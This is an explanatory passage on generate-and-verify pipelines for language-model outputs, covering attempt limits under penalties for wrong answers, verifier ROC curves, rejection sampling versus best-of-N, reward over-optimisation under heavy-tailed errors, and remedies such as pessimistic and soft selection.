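Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to submitting a correct program, a penalty to submitting a wrong one, and zero to submitting nothing. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval exercise from each model and submitted the first that passed the original tests. To see how the result depended on the number of attempts allowed, they repeated this with the programs in 1,000 random orders. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough,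 it was best not to attempt the exercises at all.

Even with unlimited compute, there is a best number of attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. The pipeline solves the easy ones early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted candidate is more likely to be wrong. For a single task with a known p, there would be no best number. Every accepted candidate would have the same chance of being correct, so if the first attempt were worth making, the hundredth would be too.

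Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this, using numbers they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. A candidate is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept all correct candidates and a quarter of the wrong ones.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −1. The expected value of an attempt is 0.87 − 0.13 × 0.25, or about 0.84, on an easy task and 0.13 − 0.87 × 0.25, or about −0.09, on a hard one. The next table shows the tasks that still have no accepted candidate before each attempt.

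| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share of those that are hard | Value added per original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 42% | +0.449 |
| Second | 33% | 83% | +0.023 |
| Third | 18% | 97% | −0.011 |

The best limit here is two attempts. Without a penalty for wrong answers, every extra attempt would help a little, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would reward unlimited attempts.

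The best limit on attempts varied a lot between models. For Code Llama, Meta's older family of programming models, the share of wrong answers rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also have no evidence on how much harm a wrong program does in real use, so their limits are examples rather than general advice.

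### What a stricter threshold can achieve

A pass/fail test has one τ and one f for each task. If the verifier gives scores, the designer can choose a threshold, and each threshold has its own τ and f. A strict threshold accepts few wrong candidates but also rejects many correct ones.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots each threshold as a point, with f on the horizontal axis and τ on the vertical axis. A threshold that accepts everything is at the top right, where both are 1. As the threshold gets stricter, the point moves down and left towards the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing.

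Suppose a verifier sorts candidates into three grades, as follows.

| Grade | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% |
| Medium | 40% | 9% |
| Low | 10% | 90% |

If the pipeline accepts both high and medium grades, then τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as in the earlier example, and the ceiling at p = 0.2 is 69%. If it accepts only high grades, τ falls to 0.5 and f to 0.01. The verifier then multiplies the odds by 50, and the ceiling rises to 93%. However, the average number of candidates the generator must draw to get one that passes, 1/s, also rises, from 3.8 to 9.3.

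On the graph, τ/f is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the chosen point. As the threshold becomes very strict, this slope approaches that of the curve itself at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single question this slope and p determine the accuracy that the pipeline approaches as it uses more and more compute. If the slope is m, the limit is

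mp / (mp + 1 − p).

For the three-grade verifier, the slope is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the limit is 93% at p = 0.2. If some threshold accepts correct candidates and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

The limit therefore depends on how the verifier treats its top-scoring candidates, which measures of its overall quality, such as τ − f, can miss. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a pipeline that submits the first candidate to pass. If the pipeline may submit any output, the paper's result implies that the verifier raises accuracy above p by p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s, which is zero when τ equals f.

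But two verifiers with the same τ − f can have very different ceilings. At p = 0.2, a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a ceiling of 69%, while one with τ = 0.8 and f = 0 has a ceiling of 100%, even though the difference is 0.8 for both. The second accepts fewer candidates, so the generator has to draw 6.3 on average to get one accepted, instead of 3.8.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

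With the pass/fail verifier from the first example (p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1), rejection sampling draws 3.8 candidates on average and is right 69% of the time. Best-of-4 uses slightly more compute but is right only 49% of the time.

The difference comes from when each method stops. Best-of-4 always draws four candidates, even if the first one passes. In 30% of cases, the verifier rejects all four, and the pipeline has to submit one of the rejects. Rejection sampling stops at the first candidate the verifier accepts and uses the compute it saves to draw more candidates when the early ones are rejected. With the three-grade verifier, rejection sampling that accepts only high grades is right 93% of the time and draws 9.3 candidates on average, while best-of-10 is right 77% of the time.

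Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N under the following conditions:

- The comparison is for a single question.
- Both methods draw the same number of candidates on average, and some threshold makes this possible.
- The ROC curve is concave, which means that a higher score never makes a candidate less likely to be correct.

The advantage disappears as compute grows, because both methods approach the same limit. A concave curve also guarantees that accuracy never falls as the pipeline uses more compute. Without concavity, drawing more candidates can lower accuracy.

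With rejection sampling, though, the designer can control compute only indirectly, through the threshold, and can't know in advance how long a question will take. Best-of-N can generate all its candidates at the same time, whereas rejection sampling has to check each candidate before drawing another. Users waiting for an answer may prefer best-of-N for its speed, even if it uses more compute.

Best-of-N can do better than a threshold method when both draw a fixed number of candidates. Iyengar compared the two using the software agent and patch-scoring model from R2E-Gym, with 16 attempts per issue. Submitting the highest-scoring patch solved 4.4 percentage points more issues than picking at random among patches that scored above a threshold, using the best of three thresholds. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' proof, because the threshold method here couldn't stop early or continue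 past 16 attempts, and it failed whenever no patch passed the threshold.

The choice of method can also depend on how far the submitted outputs are allowed to differ from the generator's usual outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues find that rejection-based methods suit a tight limit on this difference, while best-of-N suits a loose one.

### Why early results do not predict late ones

Accuracy measured with a few candidates can be a poor guide to accuracy with many, as the table shows. It lists the accuracy of best-of-N at p = 0.2 with the pass/fail verifier and with the three-grade verifier, breaking ties at random.

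| Candidates drawn | Pass/fail verifier | Three-grade verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 49% | 52% |
| 16 | 69% | 86% |
| 64 | 69% | 93% |

The verifiers are less than one percentage point apart with two candidates and 23 points apart with 64. A small pool rarely contains a candidate with a high grade, so it hardly matters whether the verifier can tell high from medium. A large pool nearly always contains at least one, and the pipeline submits it.

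Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if someone knows only the accuracy of rejection sampling up to some amount of compute, its accuracy at much higher compute could still approach anything from 0% to 100%. If the accuracy curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall, but accuracy that is still rising could level off at once or rise all the way to 100%. The result for best-of-N is similar.

Another test of the theory used school-maths questions from GSM8K (Cobbe et al.). For each of a few questions, one model generated 1,000 answers and another scored each one from 0 to 10. The ROC curve estimated from these scores predicted the accuracy of both methods very closely. However, the actual accuracy was measured by resampling the same 1,000 answers, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the theory can predict results on new answers.

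On one question, best-of-N did almost equally well with every verifier up to three candidates. With more candidates, the verifiers moved apart.

The proofs cover only single questions, so the researchers also ran both methods on all the test questions in GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the verifiers were larger models from the same family. For the same average number of candidates, rejection sampling was more accurate when that number was small, and best-of-N caught up as it grew. On GSM8K, the verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well with few candidates but differed as the number grew. The researchers stopped rejection sampling after 25 candidates and counted the question as wrong if none had passed. Rejection sampling's early advantage might be larger or smaller with a stronger generator.

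Prediction is more realistic when someone has labelled a sample of candidates as correct or wrong, because the sample gives estimates of p, τ and f. Iyengar used between 8 and 64 labelled candidates per problem to forecast success on CodeContests with up to 8,192 candidates. The forecasts were off by 2.1 percentage points on average, a small improvement on the 2.8-point error from fitting a curve to the early results and extending it.

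Forecasting best-of-N was harder. On software issues with up to 16 attempts, Iyengar's method was off by 3.3 points on average, while extending the early curve was off by 1.6. The forecast depends heavily on the few highest scores. Using the measured spread of scores gave a forecast for 16 attempts that was 2.4 points too high, but replacing the extremes with those of a bell curve made it 7.4 points too low. A small labelled sample contains few candidates that score this high, so it reveals little about the part of the ROC curve that matters most in a large pool.

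## Why can drawing more candidates make the chosen one worse?

Drawing more candidates can make the chosen one worse when the verifier assigns scores. Best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score, and that score tends to rise as the pool grows. If the very highest scores go mostly to flawed candidates that the verifier overrates, a larger pool leads to a worse submission. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. With a pass/fail verifier, extra candidates stop helping once accuracy reaches its ceiling.

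The effect of drawing more candidates therefore depends on how their average quality changes as their score rises, especially near the top of the score range.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a candidate's score equals its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The generator draws 100 candidates.

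If each of 100 candidates gets a score equal to its quality plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.8.

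In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

Selection still improves quality, even though the curse makes the winning score misleading. A random candidate has an expected quality of 0, so the winner's 1.8 is a large improvement, and the expected quality of the winner keeps growing with the pool. A noisier verifier only slows that growth. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the winner of 100 would have an expected score of 5.6 and an expected quality of 1.1. Expected quality can fall as the pool grows only if the errors follow a different pattern.

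### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose that the score is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, but a flaw in the verifier adds a bonus to the score of the remaining one. These bonuses are so large, and vary so much, that they outweigh any difference in quality.

If the pool contains no such candidate, best-of-N picks the truly best one. If it contains any, the one with the largest bonus wins, and its expected quality is 0, the same as a random draw. The table compares this verifier with the one with normal errors.

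| Candidates drawn | Quality of the best in the pool | Quality of the winner, normal errors | Quality of the winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The verifier with rare errors is better at 100 candidates but useless at 10,000. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because a check of 200 random candidates has an 82% chance of finding no errors.

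*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a pipeline that accepts only candidates scoring above a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, so extreme values are not very rare. The paper proves that if the scoring error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a much lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of accepted candidates back to that of unselected ones. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. Quality falls back because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality.

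If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. Both results require the error to be independent of quality.

To find out whether reward models' errors have a heavy tail in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. For random strings of text fragments, the smaller model's scores looked normal and the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores didn't find any high enough to suggest a heavy tail. This is only indirect evidence, because they measured the tail of the scores rather than of the errors, and their search covered a tiny part of the possible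 inputs.

### How far selection moves the output

To compare selection methods, researchers often measure how far each one shifts the submitted outputs from what the generator would normally write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probability that the pipeline submits an output with the probability that the generator writes it in one try. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the submitted outputs.

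For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the ranks of the outputs. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given one. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues use the fact that the winner of N draws has density N × u^(N − 1), which is also the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, so

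divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for ten, 3.6 for 100 and 8.2 for 10,000. It grows slowly, since multiplying the pool by ten adds at most about 2.3.

The formula is exact when no two outputs tie, and otherwise gives an upper limit. For example, if a pass/fail verifier accepts 26% of candidates, the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.26), or about 1.35, however large the pool is.

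The divergence doesn't measure quality. A pipeline that submitted the alphabetically first of 100 different outputs would also have a divergence of 3.6. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy (a rule for producing outputs) can have an enormous average score and almost no divergence. For instance, it could behave normally except for one output in a million that scores ten million, which adds 10 to the average score while hardly changing the outputs.

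*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a different measure, the Rényi divergence, to bound the score increase from best-of-N. The bound grows like (log N)^(1/θ), where θ is smaller for heavier tails. It limits how inflated the scores can get, but not how bad the outputs are.

### Early evidence of a decline

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on school maths questions rose until the generator drew about 400 solutions per question, then fell. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

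Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer partly fixed the problem. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the decline more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then selected answers with a proxy and measured the quality of the selected answers with the gold model.

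As the pool grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with the curve

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. At first the gain rises at a rate of α, and β determines how soon errors in the proxy outweigh it. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results.

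The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The divergence is d², so the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's divergence. If the peak is at 32 candidates, where the divergence is 2.5, the gain reaches zero at a divergence of 10, which takes about 59,000 candidates. A pipeline can therefore draw somewhat too many candidates without losing much.

The gold model is also a reward model, so it may share some mistakes with the proxies trained on its labels, and the experiment can't detect the mistakes they share.

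### Errors that depend on quality

If real reward models have light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues' theory predicts that selection should keep helping, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably happened because errors are not independent of quality. For example, confident padding may raise an answer's score and also make the answer worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

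Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which selection fails even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is standard normal. The score is exact for candidates with quality below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre candidates in between, it includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because candidates whose quality is actually that high are much rarer. However strict the selection, it can't raise expected quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because candidates with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.

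Khalaf and colleagues built a case where drawing more candidates eventually makes the chosen one worse. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true score for most of them. For the responses with the highest proxy scores, they reversed the relationship, so that a higher proxy score meant lower quality. As N grew, the quality of the best-of-N response rose at first, then fell as the chosen response came more often from the reversed group.

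This is the same problem as a ROC curve that isn't concave.

### Is there a better rule than best-of-N?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how close any selection method can get to an ideal policy when the reward model is imperfect. They measure the gap as the shortfall in expected true quality for a single prompt. Two quantities determine how small this shortfall can be.

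The reward model's typical error, ε, is the square root of the average squared difference between its score and the true quality, over the generator's outputs. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and the model is wrong by 1 on one output in 10,000 and right on all others, ε is 0.01.

The other is a coverage coefficient, C, which measures how well the generator covers the outputs that the ideal policy prefers. A large C means that the generator rarely produces good outputs. C is related to pass@N but differs from it. It is the ratio of the ideal policy's probability for an output to the generator's, averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. On a question with right and wrong answers, the ideal policy could be the generator with all wrong answers removed. Every ratio is then 1/p, where p is the generator's probability of answering correctly, so C is 5 when p = 0.2.

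Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + ε√N.

The C/N part falls as the pool grows, because the pool is more likely to contain good outputs. The ε√N part rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it was under the generator, including one that the reward model badly overrates. The next table uses C = 5 and ε = 0.01.

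| Candidates drawn | Too few good candidates (C/N) | Overrated candidates (ε√N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are limits on how bad the result can be, and a real pipeline may do much better. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall does grow like ε√N.

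Even with the best N, best-of-N can't guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves one proportional to ε. If ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Best-of-N does worse because N must be large enough to find good candidates but small enough to avoid overrated ones.

Best-of-N does match the best possible dependence on ε if the largest ratio of ideal to generator probability is small, not just the average ratio. On questions with right and wrong answers, all the ratios in the example are equal, so the largest equals the average and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. The argument against best-of-N applies when quality is graded, because the ideal policy might then strongly favour a few outputs that the generator almost never writes.

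### Selecting pessimistically

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives the two jobs of N to separate settings. N controls compute, and β controls caution. It works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of (score − λ)/β is 1, counting candidates below the cutoff as zero. This quantity is a candidate's weight.
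3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Submit the first one accepted.

The four scored candidates in the kennel pool received 0.62, 0.81, 0.35 and 0.58. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.54 and the weights are 0.83, 2.73, 0 and 0.43. If the pipeline keeps trying candidates in these proportions until it accepts one, it has a 68% chance of submitting the correct answer, 147. Best-of-N would always submit it. The more cautious method does worse here because the highest-scoring candidate happens to be correct.

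This method helps when the pool is large. Best-of-N can make an overrated output N times as likely, but this method caps the weight at a maximum that depends on β and the range of scores, not on N. For a fixed β and a large enough N, the shortfall therefore stays below a limit that doesn't grow with N. Accuracy can still fall if it starts above the level this limit guarantees, but it can't fall below that level.

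Huang and colleagues tested the method with several small models and reward models. For each prompt, they generated 20,000 responses and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer on GSM8K when Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini generated the responses.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
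| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random, and pessimistic selection prevented this. It did not help with the two strongest reward models. Many of the differences on the other benchmarks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N, the number of answers, at 8,192.

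### Why another proof reaches the opposite verdict

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, because the two start from different assumptions. In both, the pipeline draws independent candidates for one prompt and selects using only an imperfect score, but the papers differ on three points.

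| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected true quality | Win rate, the chance of beating a random output from the generator, with ties counting half |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared difference between score and true quality | How often it misjudges which of two random outputs is better |
| Distance between the ideal policy and the generator | Average ratio of their probabilities | How much of the ideal policy's probability exceeds M times the generator's, for a chosen M |

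Whether drawing more candidates makes the chosen one worse depends most on how success is measured. Suppose a selector usually submits an answer better than 95% of the generator's outputs, but 1% of the time submits one worse than all of them. Its win rate against a random output is 94% whether that rare answer is slightly poor or catastrophic, but its expected quality could be very different in the two cases. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare outputs that greatly affect expected quality but hardly affect the win rate.

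One of the two measures of error can also be high while the other is low. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the ranking, so best-of-N would choose the same candidates. If many outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors can scramble their ranking while the squared error stays close to zero.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is closer to practice. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, and nobody observes a true quality score for an essay or a conversation. This is a good reason to prefer their measure of the reward model's error, but a weaker reason to prefer win rate as the goal, because users may care a great deal about how bad the worst answers are.

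Win rate and expected quality are equivalent for questions with right and wrong answers. On these questions, the two papers agree that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal and that its performance can decline when N is too large.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop drawing candidates at the number, N, where the quality of the chosen one peaks. Finding that peak takes labelled data, and the best N can differ between prompts, so using one value for all of them is a compromise. A fixed N also keeps the pipeline from benefiting from more compute.

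HedgeTune, a tool from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the number of candidates, N, at which expected true quality stops rising. It requires a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, and it converts the proxy scores to ranks before calculating N. The true scores might come from people, or from a judge that is too expensive to use on every candidate.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, that there is always at most one peak, seems too broad. If it held, the search would be easy. Suppose the rare errors in the earlier example all added exactly 10 points. Expected quality would be about 2.3 with 100 candidates and 0.9 with 2,000. It would then rise to 2.5 with 100,000, because the verifier would still rank the overrated candidates correctly among themselves. A single peak is guaranteed if average quality rises with score up to some point and falls after it.

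Soft best-of-N keeps the pool but selects less aggressively. It submits a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ here is a setting the designer chooses. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. In the kennel pool with λ = 10, it would submit 147 with 79% probability. Khalaf and colleagues call this restraint hedging. When they reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores for the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the best λ had about 10% higher expected quality than best-of-N, starting from pools of about 50.

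A more realistic test used small reward models trained on imperfect labels. In some runs the true score peaked and then fell, and tuning either N or λ prevented the loss. Where the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores. A designer without labels could not know that this setting was best.

Sriraman and Block suggest the simpler rule of submitting a random candidate from a fixed top fraction of the pool. In the example with rare large errors, suppose the pipeline draws 10,000 candidates and picks at random from the top 100. About ten of those 100 are overrated, and the other 90 are excellent. The expected quality is about 2.4, compared with zero for best-of-N, and it doesn't fall as the pool grows further.

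The fraction still needs tuning. If the pipeline picked from the top ten, nearly all ten would be overrated. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule is optimal for win rate with the right fraction, and that Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can do much worse on that measure. Their argument is entirely mathematical, so it doesn't show how much the rule would help with real reward models.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the amount of caution for each prompt according to how the scores are distributed near the maximum. They call the distribution heavy-tailed when many candidates score close to the maximum, though Kwa and colleagues use the term differently. In the *Best-of-Tails* model, the chance that a candidate scores within u of a maximum of 1 is u^(1/κ). About 32% of candidates score above 0.99 when κ = 4, but only one in 100 million does when κ = 1/4.

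When high scores are rare, the method behaves more like soft best-of-N, because a candidate that stands out may be unusually good. When high scores are common, it behaves more like Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method, because insisting on the top score would gain little and increase the risk of picking an overrated candidate. Hsu and colleagues report that it outperforms fixed strategies on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

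The method needs no true scores to estimate κ, but this is also its main weakness, because many high scores could mean either that the question is easy or that the reward model overrates the answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The estimate also depends on the few highest scores, which vary a lot in a small pool.

### When a larger pool makes selection easier

Larger pools don't always make selection harder. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, generate up to 200 answers to each question and check each of its own answers many times. The pipeline averaged the verdicts and compared the closest contenders directly.

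A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, which alone could raise accuracy. To separate this effect from better selection, the researchers looked at questions where the pool already contained a correct answer. On these questions too, the pipeline chose correctly more often as the pool grew. In Brown and colleagues' experiment on MATH, by contrast, the selector found a smaller share of the available correct answers in larger pools.

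Zhao and colleagues argue that correct solutions differ in how easy they are to check. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is clear and rigorous enough for the model to recognise. As the pool grows, the highest scores increasingly go to solutions that are both correct and well written, so quality keeps rising with score, even near the top.

Repeated checking probably helped as well. Averaging many verdicts removes much of the random error that can get a wrong answer chosen by luck, but it doesn't remove mistakes the model makes every time. However, checking 200 answers 50 times each takes 10,000 runs of the model for one question.

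The result shows that a decline isn't inevitable at these pool sizes, but it doesn't rule one out in larger pools. Accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments was also still rising at 200 candidates.

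## How does one stage change what the next one receives?

When a designer changes one stage of a pipeline, the later stages receive different candidates. A better generator, for example, makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for the verifier to catch. Testing each stage separately can therefore give the wrong idea of how well the whole pipeline will work.

### Two places to lose a good candidate

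Recommendation systems have the same problem. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) studies systems with several nominators and one ranker. Each nominator is a fast, simple model that proposes one item from its own part of the catalogue. The ranker, a slower model with more information, chooses which of the proposed items the user sees.

Hron and colleagues split the system's total loss into two parts. The first-stage loss is the value of the best item in the catalogue minus the value of the best item that any nominator proposed. The second-stage loss is the value of the best proposed item minus the value of the item that the ranker chose. If the best item is worth 10, the best proposed item 7 and the chosen item 6, the first-stage loss is 3 and the second-stage loss is 1, which is the most that a better ranker could recover.

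A test built from Amazon product reviews measured both losses. In each of 5,000 rounds, the system chose one option from a set of 100 or 1,000, of which about 10% were right. The ranker received 400 numbers describing the text of each review, while each nominator received only a random subset of them. All the models kept learning from the results during the test.

With few nominators, most of the loss came from the first stage. As the researchers added nominators, the system improved and the second stage caused most of the remaining loss. Adding nominators helps even if they are bad. Ten nominators that guess at random, each from its own part of the catalogue, will propose at least one right option about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10, the coverage formula with p = 0.1).

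The loss also shifts from the first stage to the second when a generator produces more candidates. With one attempt per issue, the R2E-Gym software agent failed on 65.6% of issues, all of it first-stage loss because the selector had only one candidate. With 26 attempts, the first-stage loss fell to 35.6% and the second-stage loss rose to 13.4%. In Brown and colleagues' experiment on MATH, almost all of the loss was in the second stage at 10,000 candidates.

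These figures show where the loss happens, but that stage is not always the one to fix. In the MATH experiment, a generator that was right more often would also have made selection easier.

### A nominator that learns the wrong lesson

Developers often train each stage separately and then join them. Hron and colleagues give a small example, with two nominators and three items, in which this goes wrong.

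| Item | Average value | Who can propose it | What the nominators see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | Nominator 1 | (0, −1) |
| B | 1/2 | Nominator 2 | (1, 0) |
| C | 1 | Nominator 2 | (0, 1) |

Nominator 1 has only item A, so it always proposes A. Nominator 2 should propose C. It predicts an item's value as a weighted sum of the two visible numbers, and training chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors.

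Suppose that nominator 2 trains on all three items. Only B uses the first weight, so that weight settles at 1/2. A and C both use the second weight, but a weight of 1 would fit C exactly, while −1/4 would fit A. The best compromise is the midpoint, 3/8. The nominator then predicts 1/2 for B and 3/8 for C, and proposes B.

The ranker now receives A and B. The best even a perfect ranker can do is pick B, which has a value of 1/2. Showing the user a random item from the whole catalogue would do better, with an average value of 7/12.

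More data wouldn't help, because the nominator doesn't have access to the feature that distinguishes A. Fitting A, an item it can never propose, makes its prediction for C worse. If it were trained only on B and C, the second weight would be 1 and it would propose C.

Hron and colleagues also show that a nominator trained only on its own items can still propose the worst one. Their example has four items, worth 3/4, 1, 1/6 and 7/8, and nominator 2 can propose the last three, which it represents as (0, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. Fitting the item worth 1 requires a negative second weight, while fitting the item worth 7/8 requires a positive one, and training settles on −1/16. The nominator then predicts 1/16 for the best item, 1/6 for the worst and −1/16 for the item worth 7/8, so it proposes the worst item.

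Training on everything works here. The item worth 3/4, which nominator 2 can't propose, also looks like (0, −1) and pulls the second weight down to −7/24. This raises the prediction for the best item to 7/24, or 0.29, so the nominator proposes it. Neither way of training is safe in general, and a developer can't tell which will work by looking at a nominator alone.

Training the ranker separately is less risky. Hron and colleagues prove that if a ranker's loss stays below some limit for any candidates, even ones chosen to make it fail, the limit also holds for whatever the nominators propose. Verifiers in generate-and-filter pipelines rarely have such a guarantee.

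Hron and colleagues' remedy is to learn which nominator should handle which items instead of dividing the catalogue at random. On the Amazon data, this improved recommendations in most of the settings they tried, though not always when there was little training data.

The split into two losses applies to any pipeline that produces candidates and then picks one. The example with three items applies less directly, because a generator doesn't choose from a fixed catalogue and no subset of the answers is assigned exclusively to another model. The closest match is an early filter that has less information than the later stages, such as a small model that shortlists patches before any tests run. Hron and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer without adaptation, even to search engines, and they had no access to a live system.

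### Stronger generators and fixed tests

A verifier's false-acceptance rate depends on which wrong candidates it receives. On the original HumanEval tests, the rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar found across 17 models that more accurate models tend to have higher false-acceptance rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The correlation is 0.95 for ten models on MBPP, and the example tests in CodeContests show the same ordering. All of these models are old, but the tests haven't changed, and newer models are more accurate.

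A team that changes its generator without measuring the tests again can greatly underestimate the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose the tests accepted 2% of the old generator's wrong programs, the new generator is right 80% of the time, and every correct program passes. The team would expect 0.5% of the accepted programs to be wrong. If the tests accept 31% of the new generator's wrong programs, the true figure is 7.2%.

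Part of the increase may come from the exercises rather than the programs. A strong model fails mostly on exercises with an unusual case that is easy to overlook, and whoever wrote the original tests may have missed it too. A weak model also fails on many exercises where any test would catch the mistake.

Reward models behave differently because they have a threshold that developers can adjust. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both versions, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the bigger version's wrong answers. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each version, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce.

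The filter apparently gives the bigger model's answers higher scores whether they are right or wrong, and a stricter threshold corrects for this. Setting a new threshold requires some labelled answers from the new generator. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only option is to write better tests.

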